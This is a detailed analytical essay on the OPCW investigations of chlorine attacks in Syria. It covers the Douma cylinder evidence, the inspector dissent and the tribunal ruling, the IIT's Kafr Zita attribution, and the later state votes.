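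The cylinder in the bedroom is harder to explain. The hole in the roof measures 166 by 105 centimetres, and the IIT estimated that the cylinder and its harness were 167.5 centimetres long before the impact and about 150 afterwards, so they could have gone through lying almost flat. A finned cylinder normally falls nose first, so to land flat it must still have been swinging when it hit. The IIT's trajectory expert simulated almost 80,000 falls and found that this could happen if someone pushed the cylinder out of a helicopter tail first. In two simulations from 175 metres, the cylinder landed flat with a starting angle of 101 degrees and nose first with a starting angle of 105 degrees.

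This shows that the two cylinders could have come from the same height and landed differently, but not that a flat landing was likely, because the expert could choose the starting conditions that produced one. The cylinder then had to hit the floor without making a visible hole, turn round and bounce diagonally across the room onto the bed. The IIT called this "conceivable", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The first witnesses saw the cylinder on the bed around midnight, so if someone moved it there, they did so within hours.

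The IIT considered other ways the cylinders could have arrived. Rebels had improvised cannons that could fire objects weighing up to 800 kilograms, but the cylinders' fixed fins would not have fitted in the barrel. Carrying the cylinders upstairs would have been difficult, though less so than the IIT suggests. Its figure of 297 kilograms for a cylinder and harness includes a full load of chlorine. Someone staging the scene with bleach could have carried an empty cylinder, perhaps 125 kilograms lighter.

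Nobody can examine the cylinders again. Between 8 April and the FFM's visit, someone had turned the rooftop cylinder, removed most of its harness and added pieces of cloth to the scene. The IIT dismissed these changes as immaterial, and early photographs do show the original positions, but it still lost physical evidence. Syria then took charge of both cylinders and promised in May 2018 to keep them safe for its own investigation. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed them. The IIT had to work from measurements, photographs and the fragments the FFM had taken away.

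### The staging account and its witnesses

Syria accused the media wing of Jaysh al-Islam, the rebel group that controlled Douma, of fabricating the attack. The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019) reported that Russia blamed the White Helmets. The IIT examined allegations that included fake hospital scenes, bodies brought from elsewhere, cylinders carried into place, and bleach or pesticide spread around them.

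The main physical evidence for rebel involvement was a warehouse that Syria asked the FFM to visit because it suspected chemical weapons production there. Laboratories found hexamine, and the FFM linked this and the other chemicals in the warehouse to explosives. The warehouse also held a yellow cylinder that Syria said contained chlorine. It had no harness, and its protective cap was still on. The inspectors did not sample its contents, for safety reasons, and the IIT could not determine whether it was connected to the attack. A rebel store of chlorine would not prove that the attack was staged, but it would show that the rebels had one of the materials needed to stage it, so the cylinder remains an unresolved part of the case.

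The IIT asked Syria and Russia for evidence to support their account. Syria did not answer a December 2021 request and never shared the results of its own investigation. Russia replied in February 2022 that the IIT's mandate was unlawful, and sent nothing to support its claims.

Anyone who argues that the bodies came from elsewhere has to explain how 43 named people, 19 of them children, died without visible wounds. The IIT saw no such wounds in verified footage, and no witness described any. The IIT also noted that the bodies carried out in the early hours of 8 April were fully stiff, and inferred that the people had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours before that. This rules out old corpses, but not deaths earlier on 7 April, before the attack.

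On 26 April 2018, while the FFM was still working in Syria, Russia and Syria brought a group of Douma residents to The Hague. They included hospital staff and an 11-year-old boy who had appeared in footage of patients being hosed down. The residents told diplomats and journalists that there had been no chemical attack, that patients had suffered from smoke and dust, and that strangers had caused panic by shouting about chemicals.

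Much of this could be true without disproving the attack. The hospital was about 200 metres from the apartment block. Medical staff told the IIT that more than 100 people came in, most with mild symptoms, and the IIT's toxicologist accepted that dust from the bombing might explain some of the mild cases. People who saw only the hospital could honestly report coughing and panic without knowing how 43 people had died in another building.

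The witnesses may also have been unable to speak freely. The IIT received what it considered reliable indications that medical staff and rescuers had faced threats and coercion, though it did not use this to draw conclusions about the perpetrator. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, medics who had treated patients in Douma told the news agency AFP that Syrian officials had pressured them into giving false testimony. Their retractions call for as much caution as their original statements, because the medics again live under one of the parties to the war. But the retractions fit what the IIT had heard while Assad was still in office.

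The new government's offer of access to witnesses and physical evidence gives the OPCW a chance to settle some of the open questions, but the organisation does not appear to have published new physical evidence from Douma yet. Inspectors could interview the Hague witnesses again and examine the apartments that were locked in 2018. They could also revive the plan to exhume the dead. After all these years, the remains are unlikely to show traces of chlorine, but DNA could confirm the names, and bones could show whether the victims had been shot or crushed.

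## When inspectors disagree with the report

Two people who had worked on the Douma case objected to how the OPCW handled it. Brendan Whelan, an organic chemist, was the main author of the first draft report. Ian Henderson, a former inspection team leader, wrote the "Engineering Assessment", which argued that someone had probably placed the cylinders by hand. The OPCW penalised both men for breaching confidentiality, and in late 2025 an international tribunal set aside the penalty against Whelan.

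Almost everyone who has written about the dispute, including the OPCW, took a side, so the dates and the quoted letters are more reliable than anyone's account of the other side's motives.

### The draft of June 2018

Whelan belonged to the FFM but stayed at its command post in Damascus because he had not completed the training for field work. His draft ran to more than 100 pages and included the German toxicologists' doubts that chlorine had killed the victims. According to *‘Highly Protected’* (Maté, 2026), by a journalist who has long campaigned for the two men, the team leader and other colleagues had approved the draft. Senior officials then prepared a replacement that claimed evidence of chemical weapons use. Whelan discovered it at the last minute and protested by email, and the replacement never appeared.

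The OPCW published a 34-page interim report in July and held back the remaining material for further analysis. According to Al-Bab, a blog that has argued against the staging theory for years, this was not odd, since Whelan's draft had left important questions unresolved. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) says that Whelan, after raising some concerns, confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters had agreed on the interim text.

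This agreement undermines the claim that the OPCW published the interim report over its author's objections. It does not excuse the replacement that Whelan stopped, and it does not apply to the final report, which the OPCW issued six months after he left. Whelan's objection in June 2018 changed what states received, but only because he happened to notice the new text in time. Neither side describes a rule that required senior officials to show their changes to the drafters.

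The two sides also disagree about when Whelan left the team. Governments had sent the team leader questions about the interim report. The OPCW later told the tribunal that Whelan came to the office every day demanding to see the questions and answers, and that the team leader refused because Whelan had completed his handover on 12 July. Whelan (2026) says that he asked once. He also quotes a letter from the Director-General, Fernando Arias, saying that he had remained on the team until he completed the handover "by 3 August 2018". The OPCW, which records everyone who handles a soil sample, therefore gave two dates for the departure of the report's main author.

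### Henderson's study of the cylinders

The OPCW maintains that Henderson was never a member of the FFM, because his name is not on its deployment mandates. He was on duty at the command post and helped the team by taking samples at a hospital, taking measurements at one location and processing the cylinders. His later task was to list the confidential information about the cylinders and work out what further studies would require.

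According to the inquiry, he then contacted companies in July 2018 about an engineering study without permission, and the team leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. In August he engaged university professors anyway and led them to believe that the OPCW had hired them. In September he obtained written authorisation from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's instruction, and promised to give the university only public material. Investigators later examined the USB drive he had given the professors and found documents and images in the OPCW's highest secrecy category.

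Henderson did not answer the investigators, so their report lacks his side. He appears in a United Nations document (2020) as a member of the FFM team that went to Douma, and he complains there of a "management lockdown" that he said worried other inspectors too. Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW’s Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020) reports that inspectors who had been to Douma complained of being excluded from the work that followed.

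The argument about his formal membership is less important than either side suggests. Someone who measured a cylinder may notice something that an expert working from photographs would miss, whether or not he was formally a member of the team. But being there did not give the inspector access to the simulations and expert opinions that the FFM obtained later.

Al-bab's *OPCW chief speaks about the Douma leaked document* describes a private briefing on 28 May 2019 at which Arias gave member states the OPCW's version. The OPCW said it left out the study because it touched on who was responsible, which the FFM had no mandate to decide. Officials told Henderson to give it to the IIT instead.

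That reason is weak, because whether a cylinder fell or someone placed it also bears on whether an attack took place. The FFM had itself consulted three outside experts about the cylinders. Still, passing the study to the IIT led it to publish a proper technical reply in January 2023. The reply came almost four years after Henderson finished his study, and by then positions in the public argument had hardened.

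### Whelan's letters to the Director-General

The final report appeared on 1 March 2019. Whelan wrote to Arias that month to protest that it omitted the toxicologists' opinion and the low levels of chlorinated chemicals in the samples. He received no reply. In April he asked a senior director to help him get a meeting. By his account, the Chief of Cabinet, who ran Arias's office, answered that protocol made a meeting difficult, but that Whelan could post another letter and might get a meeting if its contents justified one.

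Whelan objects that the Chief of Cabinet had been France's representative to the OPCW when France joined the air strikes on Syria after the Douma attack. The objection is fair even if the official behaved impeccably, because a complaint that a report suits certain governments should not have to go through a former diplomat of one of them.

Arias replied on 7 June, after Henderson's study had leaked. Whelan says the reply dealt with none of his concerns and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. In August he emailed two colleagues who had gone with him to see the toxicologists and asked them to help raise the matter. They forwarded his email to the Chief of Cabinet, who wrote back, "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person." The same day, the OPCW notified Whelan that he was a suspect in the leak. He learned of the Chief of Cabinet's reply only when the OPCW submitted it to the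 tribunal.

By August an inquiry was under way, which gave the OPCW an ordinary reason to keep its staff away from him. But in March and April there was no inquiry, nothing had leaked, and Arias could still have had someone answer the substance of the complaint.

The letters then became part of the case against Whelan. Maté quotes the OPCW complaining to the tribunal that they contained "specific and detailed information" from the toxicologists, which was secret and had been left out of the final report. The OPCW may have had a legitimate concern about how a former employee stored and sent such material. But nobody can show that a report omits important evidence without describing it, and the Chief of Cabinet had suggested a letter. The OPCW needed to give Whelan a secure way to submit one.

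Consortium News reports that one OPCW director hesitated to press Whelan's concerns for fear of feeding "the Russian narrative". If that is accurate, Russia's campaign against the OPCW made it harder for the organisation to correct its mistakes.

### The leaks

Henderson's study appeared around 13 May 2019 on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics and activists who disputed reports of chemical attacks by the Syrian government. Two days later the OPCW suspended him and had him escorted out of the building.

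Russia may have seen the study first. On 26 April it had sent the OPCW a letter with points about the cylinders that Al-Bab considers remarkably similar to Henderson's. The similarity is suspicious but not conclusive, because Russian forces had controlled access to both buildings and Russian engineers could have made the same observations.

In October 2019 Whelan, a former member of the FFM, appeared in Brussels under the name "Alex", claiming to have emails, text messages and suppressed drafts, as al-bab's *‘Alex the Whistleblower’* recounts. The Courage Foundation, an organisation close to WikiLeaks, had arranged for him to address an invited panel. The panel found him convincing and urged everyone involved in the investigation to report "differing observations" to a forum of member states. WikiLeaks published the first document in late November and nine more over the following weeks.

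Publication through activists distorted what the two men had written. Henderson's study expressed its conclusions as probabilities, but the Working Group announced that staging was now "beyond reasonable doubt". According to Al-Bab, Whelan reportedly claimed that his draft had called Douma "a non chemical-related event", but the draft listed such an incident as one possibility and did not rule out a chemical attack. Nobody outside his circle could check his claim for a month, because the draft was still unpublished.

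When the documents came out, al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) concluded that they disproved the charge of doctoring and cast doubt on the claim that managers had systematically ignored staff. The documents are better evidence against systematic suppression than against Whelan's narrower complaint that the final report left out one particular expert opinion.

### The confidentiality inquiry

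In July 2019, Arias opened an inquiry into the leak of Henderson's study. Melono (2020) told member states that she had led it as his deputy, with the help of two external investigators. They interviewed 29 people. The OPCW reported that Henderson and Whelan had refused to cooperate. According to Al-Bab's fuller account, Henderson declined an interview, and Whelan replied with questions and demands about the inquiry's procedure and scope.

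The report of 6 February 2020 found that both Henderson and Whelan had disclosed confidential information to people who had no need to know it. Henderson's recipients included the professors and at least seven members of staff, while Whelan's were staff he had approached after leaving. The investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had sent the study to the website. Whelan blurs this distinction when he writes that Arias sanctioned him for contributing to the leak. The published report does not mention the Brussels meeting or WikiLeaks, although a charge that Whelan disclosed information to outsiders might have been easier to prove in those cases.

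The inquiry was only partly independent and external, though the Daily Herald reported it as both. Arias chose his own deputy to lead it. Its report cited Whelan's letter to Arias as evidence that Whelan wanted to influence the investigation. Arias then decided the penalty, which included a lifetime bar on working for the OPCW. The organisation said it had followed its confidentiality policy, which member states had adopted. If so, the policy allowed the official who had received a complaint to punish the person who made it.

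Arias told member states that the men were "not whistle-blowers" but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views, and he called their conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong" (Diplomat Magazine, *OPCW's Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*). The inquiry had examined who gave which documents to whom, not whether those conclusions were correct, and a breach of secrecy does not make a calculation about a falling cylinder wrong. Arias used a disciplinary report to dismiss a scientific argument, which made it easier for critics to present the discipline as a way of suppressing that argument.

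The remedies dealt only with secrecy and gave inspectors no way to record disagreement. Staff would receive more confidentiality training and sign an annual statement about their obligations, and the OPCW would compare its rules with those of six other international organisations.

### What the tribunal decided

Whelan took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva, which hears disputes between international organisations and their staff. The tribunal issued its ruling in late 2025 (number 5122, according to TRANSCEND Media Service). The ruling attracted little attention until 30 April 2026, when Maté published an article by Whelan about it.

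The tribunal set aside the OPCW's 2020 and 2022 disciplinary decisions against Whelan, according to *Whistleblower Vindicated* in the Substack newsletter kevorkalmassian. The tribunal found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges and had violated his right to due process. It awarded him 20,000 euros in moral damages, which compensate for non-financial harm, and 2,000 euros in costs. Al-Bab reports that he had initially asked for 350,000 euros.

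Accounts differ on what the OPCW must now withdraw. Maté refers to the decision against Whelan, while Al-Bab says the order appears to cover the inquiry report as well. Al-Bab also notes that the report was still on the OPCW's website in 2026.

The judgment settled an employment dispute. The tribunal did not decide whether chlorine killed the people in the apartment block, whether the cylinders fell from a helicopter, or whether the OPCW was right to omit the toxicologists' opinion. Even the Substack account, which celebrates the ruling, acknowledges that it left the dispute over the Douma evidence unresolved. A flawed procedure also does not prove that Whelan followed the confidentiality rules.

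Whelan also argues that the case vindicated him because the OPCW "unequivocally" confirmed his main allegations in its submissions. Those submissions are one party's pleadings, and in the passage that Maté quotes, the OPCW acknowledged only that the toxicologists' information was not in the final report, which any reader of the report and the leaked minutes already knew. It did not admit to leaving the information out to reach a particular conclusion.

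The ruling does weaken the inquiry's findings about Whelan, because he had to defend himself without proper notice of the charges. The OPCW had treated his questions about procedure as a refusal to cooperate, but they now look reasonable.

### Incomplete information and omitted evidence

The OPCW's main reply to Whelan and Henderson is that they had seen only part of the evidence. Between August 2018 and February 2019, the FFM did most of its analysis, examined many of the interviews, received laboratory results and consulted the three engineering experts. Whelan had left by the end of August, and Henderson had stopped supporting the team. This is a good reason to distrust any conclusion they draw about the whole case.

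It does not answer Whelan's complaint about the toxicologists. He was at the meeting in June 2018, and later evidence could not change what the experts had said there. If other toxicologists disagreed with them, the FFM could have reported both opinions and explained which it preferred. Confidentiality does not explain the omission either, because the FFM mentioned its later consultations with toxicologists without naming anyone.

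But Whelan overstates his case when he claims the omitted material would have reversed the report's conclusions. The FFM's finding did not depend on linking the symptoms to chlorine, and nobody has shown that including the toxicologists' opinion would have changed the result.

### Ways to record a disagreement

The treaty's general rules of verification already offer one solution, which is to let inspectors attach "differing observations" to an inspection report. The Brussels panel's appeal used the same phrase. Whether the rule applied to the FFM is debatable, because the FFM worked under a separate arrangement with Syria, but the OPCW could have followed the same practice.

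Such a minority annex would have put Henderson's calculation next to the outside experts' answer in March 2019, and he would have had less reason to welcome a leak. But a hostile government might quote the annex and ignore the report, and a government could press an inspector of its own nationality to write one. The OPCW could limit these risks by accepting annexes only from people who had worked on the disputed point, requiring them to set out their evidence, and printing the team's reply in the same document.

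An independent scientific review, which the OPCW's working group on investigative science had recommended, would deal with errors before publication. A competent reviewer would probably have asked Henderson why he assumed a minimum drop of 500 metres, and asked the FFM how several uncertain findings added up to a firmer conclusion. But review takes time and gives more people access to secrets. Critics will also doubt the reviewers' independence if the Director-General picks them for each case, so it would be better to draw them by lot from a list that states had approved in advance.

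In a protected internal appeal, someone outside the Director-General's office would receive the complaint through a secure channel and have to give a reasoned answer by a deadline. Former staff would need to be able to appeal too, since Whelan had left before the report he objected to was written. This would keep secret material inside the organisation, but the outcome would also stay secret, and a body that nobody can observe may bury complaints. Publishing the number of appeals and a short account of each result would make that harder.

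An appeal of this kind also needs rules that are fair to a complainant who becomes a suspect. *Tip of the Month* (Fishman, 2021) discusses a 2016 judgment on a man UNESCO had dismissed for sexual harassment. He had not received the full witness statements or the witnesses' names. This would normally breach due process, but the ILO tribunal looked for "a reasonable balance" between his rights and confidentiality. An organisation may therefore be able to protect some of its sources in a disciplinary case, but it still has to tell the accused what the allegations are.

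The easiest measure is a complete list of the experts consulted, with each expert's field, the date, the question and a summary of the answer, but no names. Maté points out that the trip to Germany is missing even from the final report's timeline of the mission. A mandatory list would have forced the FFM either to disclose the trip or to make a false statement. Such a list might still identify experts in a small field, and some might be less frank if they knew that states would read their first impressions. An early opinion based on a few videos could also seem as weighty as a later one based on the full file, so each entry should include what material the expert had seen.

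The OPCW could adopt the list without waiting for the others, because it requires no new body and leaves little room for political abuse. An annex is harder to manage but would still be needed when an inspector reads the team's answer and remains unconvinced.

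## Naming the perpetrator

Chlorine was used in the Syrian town of Saraqib in February 2018, and witnesses told the FFM that a helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The FFM had no authority to name the perpetrator, but TRT World's *Chlorine likely used in February attack in Syria's Idlib* added that only Syrian government forces were known to have helicopters. This was wrong, because Russia was also flying military helicopters in Syria. The IIT has to establish which air force, base and unit a helicopter came from.

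### What the IIT may decide

The IIT identifies people, groups and governments that took part in an attack, directly or indirectly. It cannot convict anyone, which is up to courts, or make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention, which is up to member states. The team's fifth report (OPCW, 2026) separates factual findings about who did what from legal findings about whether the act was wrongful and what follows from it.

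For a government, this distinction makes little practical difference. The Convention bans all use of chemical weapons, so once the IIT has found that a state's air force dropped chlorine on people, few legal questions remain. The distinction matters more for an individual, who may have had no part in a particular order and whose defence only a court would hear. The IIT identifies individuals, but the OPCW blacks out their names in the public version and gives them to member states in a classified annex. The public version of the fifth report records several approaches to the Syrian government, but none to the commander it identifies.

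### Competing explanations

The IIT chooses cases by the severity of the attack, the type of chemical, and the amount and reliability of the available information. This is a sensible use of a small team, but it means the IIT's reports are not a representative sample of chemical attacks in Syria.

The fifth report deals with an attack on Kafr Zita, an opposition-held town north of the city of Hama, on 1 October 2016. The IIT started with four possible explanations:

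- Someone released a chemical on the ground and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack. The casualties were real.
- Nobody used a chemical. Someone planted an empty commercial cylinder and filmed people pretending to be ill.
- An aircraft dropped the chemical.
- Someone launched or spread it in another way.

In each case, the IIT also considered whether commanders had organised the operation or a rogue unit had acted alone. It then hired nine outside specialists who had not worked on the case. The two toxicologists received anonymised accounts to reduce bias.

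### One cylinder in Kafr Zita

Opposition forces had launched an offensive in late August 2016 and captured villages within 13 kilometres of the Hama airbase. On the evening of 1 October, a yellow cylinder struck the top of a cave system outside Kafr Zita, next to two ventilation openings, and rolled to the valley floor. Opposition fighters held the caves, and an underground hospital lay about 300 metres away. Nobody died, but the IIT identified 62 people with symptoms consistent with chlorine exposure, at least 35 of whom received hospital treatment.

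The IIT found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military Mi-8/17 helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder. The FFM had received the cylinder in April 2017, and it had been in OPCW custody since. A munitions specialist matched it to photographs taken the morning after the attack.

In October 2024 the IIT took 12 samples of rust, paint and brass from the cylinder. Rust from the neck contained about seven times as much chloride as rust from the body, as one would expect if chlorine had escaped at the top. A forensic laboratory exposed brass to chlorine gas, bleach and hydrochloric acid. Only the gas produced the red-brown colour of the broken valve in the early photographs, while bleach turned the brass black-green. In its Douma report, the IIT had described no comparable bleach test and had left out the concentrations, which it published this time.

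The chemical evidence makes it very unlikely that someone faked the residues with bleach, but it cannot rule out a staged release of real chlorine. Someone with no expertise could have produced much the same residues by opening a full chlorine cylinder on the ground, although the IIT argued that faking them would have required skilled chemists and several chemicals. The damage to the cylinder is the best evidence against a staged release.

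The cylinder's nose bulged outwards. A ballistics expert simulated impacts on rocky soil and found that the bulge matched an impact at 120 metres per second, within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the ground. Pushing the cylinder off the valley's ridge could not have caused this damage. The ridge is at most about 30 metres above the valley floor, and an object falling 30 metres lands at about 24 metres per second (√(2gh)), with about one twenty-fifth of the energy it would have at 120 metres per second.

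Someone could in theory have made the bulge artificially. The FFM had found no traces of explosives on the cylinder, but this does not rule out the use of pressurised gas or liquid. The IIT relied on the expert's judgement that such work would have been "exceedingly complex".

Another expert then simulated more than 40,000 drops and found three combinations that fitted the damage:

- a helicopter flying at 10 metres per second, above 800 metres
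- a helicopter flying at 70 metres per second, above 550 metres
- a plane flying at 110 metres per second, no higher than 150 metres

The simulations varied the aircraft's height and speed and calculated how fast the cylinder would land. The IIT compared the results with a single impact speed, the ballistics expert's figure of 120 metres per second, so the number of simulations is less impressive than it looks. The IIT published no margin of error for that figure. A modest error would change the calculated aircraft heights, but the figure would have to be wrong by a factor of five to make a drop from the ridge possible.

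The IIT rejected the plane because it would have had to fly unusually low and slowly, in a direction no witness described. The straps around the cylinder were also too weak to hold it reliably under a wing, and 20 witnesses reported seeing or hearing a helicopter. The IIT rejected a cannon because the barrel would have had to be at least five times as wide as that of modern field artillery.

The remaining possibility was that the cylinder had been reused from an earlier attack. The IIT compared the red-brown valve from Kafr Zita with one from Saraqib, which was red-brown within 12 hours of the attack there and had a layer of corrosion two weeks later. This suggests that the Kafr Zita valve had been exposed to chlorine recently, although two photographs from Saraqib are not enough to date the exposure to the day. The IIT knew of no other nearby attack from which the cylinder could have come.

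The design of the munition is better evidence. The cylinder had a metal cradle with three fins, which investigators had not documented before but later found at the sites of several attacks attributed to the government. A forger would more likely have copied a munition that the government was already known to use.

### From the helicopter to a commander

Thirteen airfields were within range of an Mi-8/17. The IIT ruled out six held by opposition forces, which had no crewed aircraft, and Aleppo's airport, which it considered too close to the front line. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17s at four of the remaining six: Hama, Shayrat, T4 and Khmeimim. The IIT chose Hama, the closest of the four, mainly because of witness statements and military analysis. The witnesses included at least five spotters, members of a network that watched for aircraft and listened to pilots' radio traffic to warn people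 of attacks.

Russia and Syria both flew this type of helicopter and jointly controlled the airspace. The IIT wrote that it had no information that anyone other than the Syrian air force had operated the helicopter in question. The conclusion that the Syrian air force operated it is reasonable, since Syrian helicopters were based at Hama, but the published report mentions no witness who recognised the helicopter's markings.

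The helicopters at Hama officially belonged to a squadron of the 63rd Helicopter Brigade. According to documents and at least one witness, the air force had put several of them under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite unit leading the defence of Hama. The IIT also had information that the military leadership had given operational commanders the authority to use chlorine. It found no sign of a rogue unit, but it could not establish who ordered this attack.

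The attribution becomes less certain as it becomes more specific. Suppose the IIT is 95% sure of each of four steps, given the ones before it: a helicopter dropped the cylinder, the helicopter was Syrian, it came from Hama, and the Tiger Forces controlled it. The chance that the first two are right is about 90%, and the chance that all four are right is about 81% (0.95⁴). The finding against Syria is therefore more certain than the finding against the unit. The IIT uses the same phrase, "reasonable grounds", for both, so readers cannot see the difference.

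### What Syria's cooperation added

The Assad government never answered the IIT's June 2024 request for information. In February 2025 the new government promised full access, and in September it gave the IIT documents. This was the first time Syria had cooperated with an IIT investigation.

They included flight records for the Hama airbase on the day of the attack, which list no Mi-8/17 taking off at a suitable time. The IIT's experts replied that the air force might have left a chemical mission out of its records for secrecy. That is plausible, but the missing entry is still some evidence against a flight from Hama. If the air force omitted half of its chemical flights, the missing entry should halve the odds that the helicopter came from Hama. If it omitted nine in ten, the odds should fall by only a tenth. The IIT could look for other omissions, for example in the records for 25 March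 2017, when, according to its first report, a helicopter left Hama with chlorine, but it does not report having done so.

The comparison with the flight records also depends on knowing when the attack took place. The IIT put it between 19:00 and 19:40, based on 18 witnesses and a social media alert at 19:17. But at least 14 witnesses described a yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, and sunset was at 18:16 according to the IIT's own weather data. The report does not address this contradiction. Perhaps the witnesses misremembered the light after so many years, but if the attack happened earlier, the IIT may have looked for the flight at the wrong time.

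The new government came to power by defeating the old one, so its documents need the same scrutiny as soil samples from the White Helmets. The flight records are somewhat reassuring, because anyone forging evidence against Assad would probably have added the missing flight.

The IIT did not visit Kafr Zita even after Syria opened the country to it. It cited security and logistics, and its experts expected little new evidence after so much time and damage. Documents may now be more useful than a visit. Syria's state news agency reports that the government has given the OPCW about 100,000 documents (Jeles 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). If they include an order or a request for munitions, it could fill the gap in the evidence on the chain of command.

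### A correction to the report

A table in the fifth report lists the markings stamped into the cylinder, including an abbreviation for chlorine, the year 2001 and the names of two Chinese companies. On 31 March 2026 the OPCW (2026) published a corrigendum, or formal correction, that added a note below the table. According to the note, the markings serve only to describe the cylinder and are not meant to indicate its origin or contents.

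The OPCW made this change openly, in a dated document that shows exactly what it added. But it did not say why it made the correction or whether anyone had asked for it. It may have wanted to avoid suggesting that the Chinese companies had supplied a chemical weapon, though that is a guess.

The correction is also incomplete. In other passages of the report, the IIT still treats the markings as evidence that the cylinder was made for chlorine and had contained it, which conflicts with the note. The finding does not depend on those passages, because two laboratories measured high chloride levels in rust from inside the cylinder.

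Another problem in the table is the wall thickness. The munitions specialist read one marking as 3.05 millimetres, but the IIT measured about 6 millimetres and did not explain the difference. By a rough calculation, a steel shell of this size would weigh about 36 kilograms with the thinner wall and 71 kilograms with the thicker one, without fittings. The marked weight is 90 kilograms, so the measurement is probably right and the specialist may have misinterpreted the marking.

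### Douma and the other reports

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) attributed the Douma attack to the Syrian air force in its third report, in January 2023. It concluded that at least one Mi-8/17 helicopter, operating under the control of the Tiger Forces, left the Dumayr airbase and dropped two cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40 on 7 April 2018. Chlorine from one of them killed 43 people whom the team could name. The IIT considered data on 70 samples, statements from 66 witnesses and more than 19,000 files.

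The physical evidence was in some ways better for Kafr Zita, though the attack was older and investigated later. The OPCW had kept the Kafr Zita cylinder, whereas Syria reported that both Douma cylinders had been destroyed before the IIT could examine them. People who left Douma after the attack also destroyed possible evidence or left it behind, because they feared searches and retaliation on the way out.

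The IIT has published five reports:

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Named as responsible | Years from attack to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin on two days, chlorine on 25 March | Syrian air force | 3.0 |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, Tiger Forces | 3.2 |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, Tiger Forces | 4.8 |
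| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State | 8.5 |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, Tiger Forces | 9.3 |

The Syrian Network for Human Rights counts six attacks that the IIT has attributed to Assad's forces. It describes the fifth report as the most recent, and no sixth appears to have followed. The Marea report shows that the IIT is willing to blame an enemy of the Syrian government, but one case out of seven is weak evidence about bias when the team chooses its own cases.

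The IIT's first report went further than the FFM, which had not been certain that anyone used a chemical weapon in Ltamenah on 30 March 2017. The IIT named the type of plane, its brigade and its airbase. Al-Bab (2020) quotes the finding that the sarin bomb affected at least 60 people. TRT World's *Syrian regime air force behind chemical attacks, OPCW team finds* reports that the team's head, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, said attacks of this kind would only have happened on orders from Syria's military leadership. That was an inference from how the Syrian military worked, and almost six years later the IIT still could not trace the order for the attack on Kafr Zita.

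The IIT also uses findings from its earlier cases as evidence in later ones. In the Kafr Zita case, it cited earlier cases with similar cylinders and the same use of helicopters by the Tiger Forces. This pattern is useful evidence, but the same team established most of it with the same methods, so a mistake in an earlier report could carry over into a later one.

When the Douma report came out, Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said, "The world now knows the facts" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*). He claimed more certainty than "reasonable grounds to believe" allows.

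### Delay, secrecy and borrowed information

The IIT's report came more than nine years after the attack on Kafr Zita, but the IIT's investigation took less than two years. The FFM did not publish its finding until January 2022, and the IIT started work on the case in March 2024. Most of the delay came before the IIT was involved, so earlier FFM findings would help more than faster work by the IIT. The delay harmed the witness evidence, on which the choice of Hama depends heavily, more than it harmed the photographs and satellite images.

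The Assad government's refusal to admit the IIT added to the problem. The refusal did not prove guilt, since a government may have other secrets to protect, and the IIT based its attributions on other evidence. But a government should not benefit from blocking an investigation, so the lack of a site visit that Syria itself prevented justifies caution about particular details but not rejection of the whole finding.

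The IIT keeps its witnesses and most of its experts anonymous. Witnesses may face revenge, so outsiders have to accept that they cannot question them. There is much less reason to hide the experts' work. Maté objects that nobody outside the OPCW can identify the toxicologist in the Douma case. The toxicologist's reasoning matters more than the name, and the OPCW could publish the experts' full reports without names. Engineers anywhere, including in Russia, could then repeat the simulation that produced the speed of 120 metres per second, on which the Kafr Zita attribution depends.

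The IIT asks states, organisations and individuals for information but cannot compel them to provide it, so a state could hand over only the intelligence that supports its position. This risk was smaller in the Kafr Zita case because the OPCW held the cylinder itself and no state gave the IIT comprehensive flight-tracking data.

Non-governmental organisations also help the IIT to find witnesses. The IIT does not pay these organisations, and it requires them to ensure that nobody has pressured a witness. SNHR (2026) describes itself as a primary source for all of the IIT's reports, and it welcomed the finding on Kafr Zita. An organisation with a strong view can still supply accurate evidence, but readers need to know how much of the case depends on that organisation's help. The IIT reports a total of 53 witness statements for Kafr Zita but does not show how many came through the same organisation.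 It could publish that breakdown for each main finding without naming any witnesses.

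## How states accept, reject or obstruct a finding

Only states can penalise a state named in a report by the OPCW's investigators, and they do so by voting. They also vote on the investigators' mandate and budget. Russia ended the JIM with a veto in November 2017, but seven months later it could not stop the OPCW's members from giving the same task to the Secretariat.

### The voting rules and the votes

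A substantive resolution in the 15-member UN Security Council needs nine votes in favour, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. No state has a veto in the OPCW, whose two political bodies, the Executive Council and the Conference of the States Parties, decide by a two-thirds majority. The Conference does not count abstentions, but the Executive Council needs 28 of its 41 members in favour, so an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against.

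| Date | Proposal | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council: renew the JIM | 11 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Vetoed |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council: renew the JIM | 11 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Vetoed |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council: extend the JIM by 30 days | 12 for, 2 against, 1 abstention | Vetoed |
| 27 June 2018 | Conference: have the Secretariat identify perpetrators | 82 for, 24 against | Adopted |
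| 9 July 2020 | Executive Council: give Syria 90 days to correct its conduct | 29 for, 3 against, 9 abstentions | Adopted |
| 21 April 2021 | Conference: suspend some of Syria's rights | 87 for, 15 against, 34 abstentions | Adopted |

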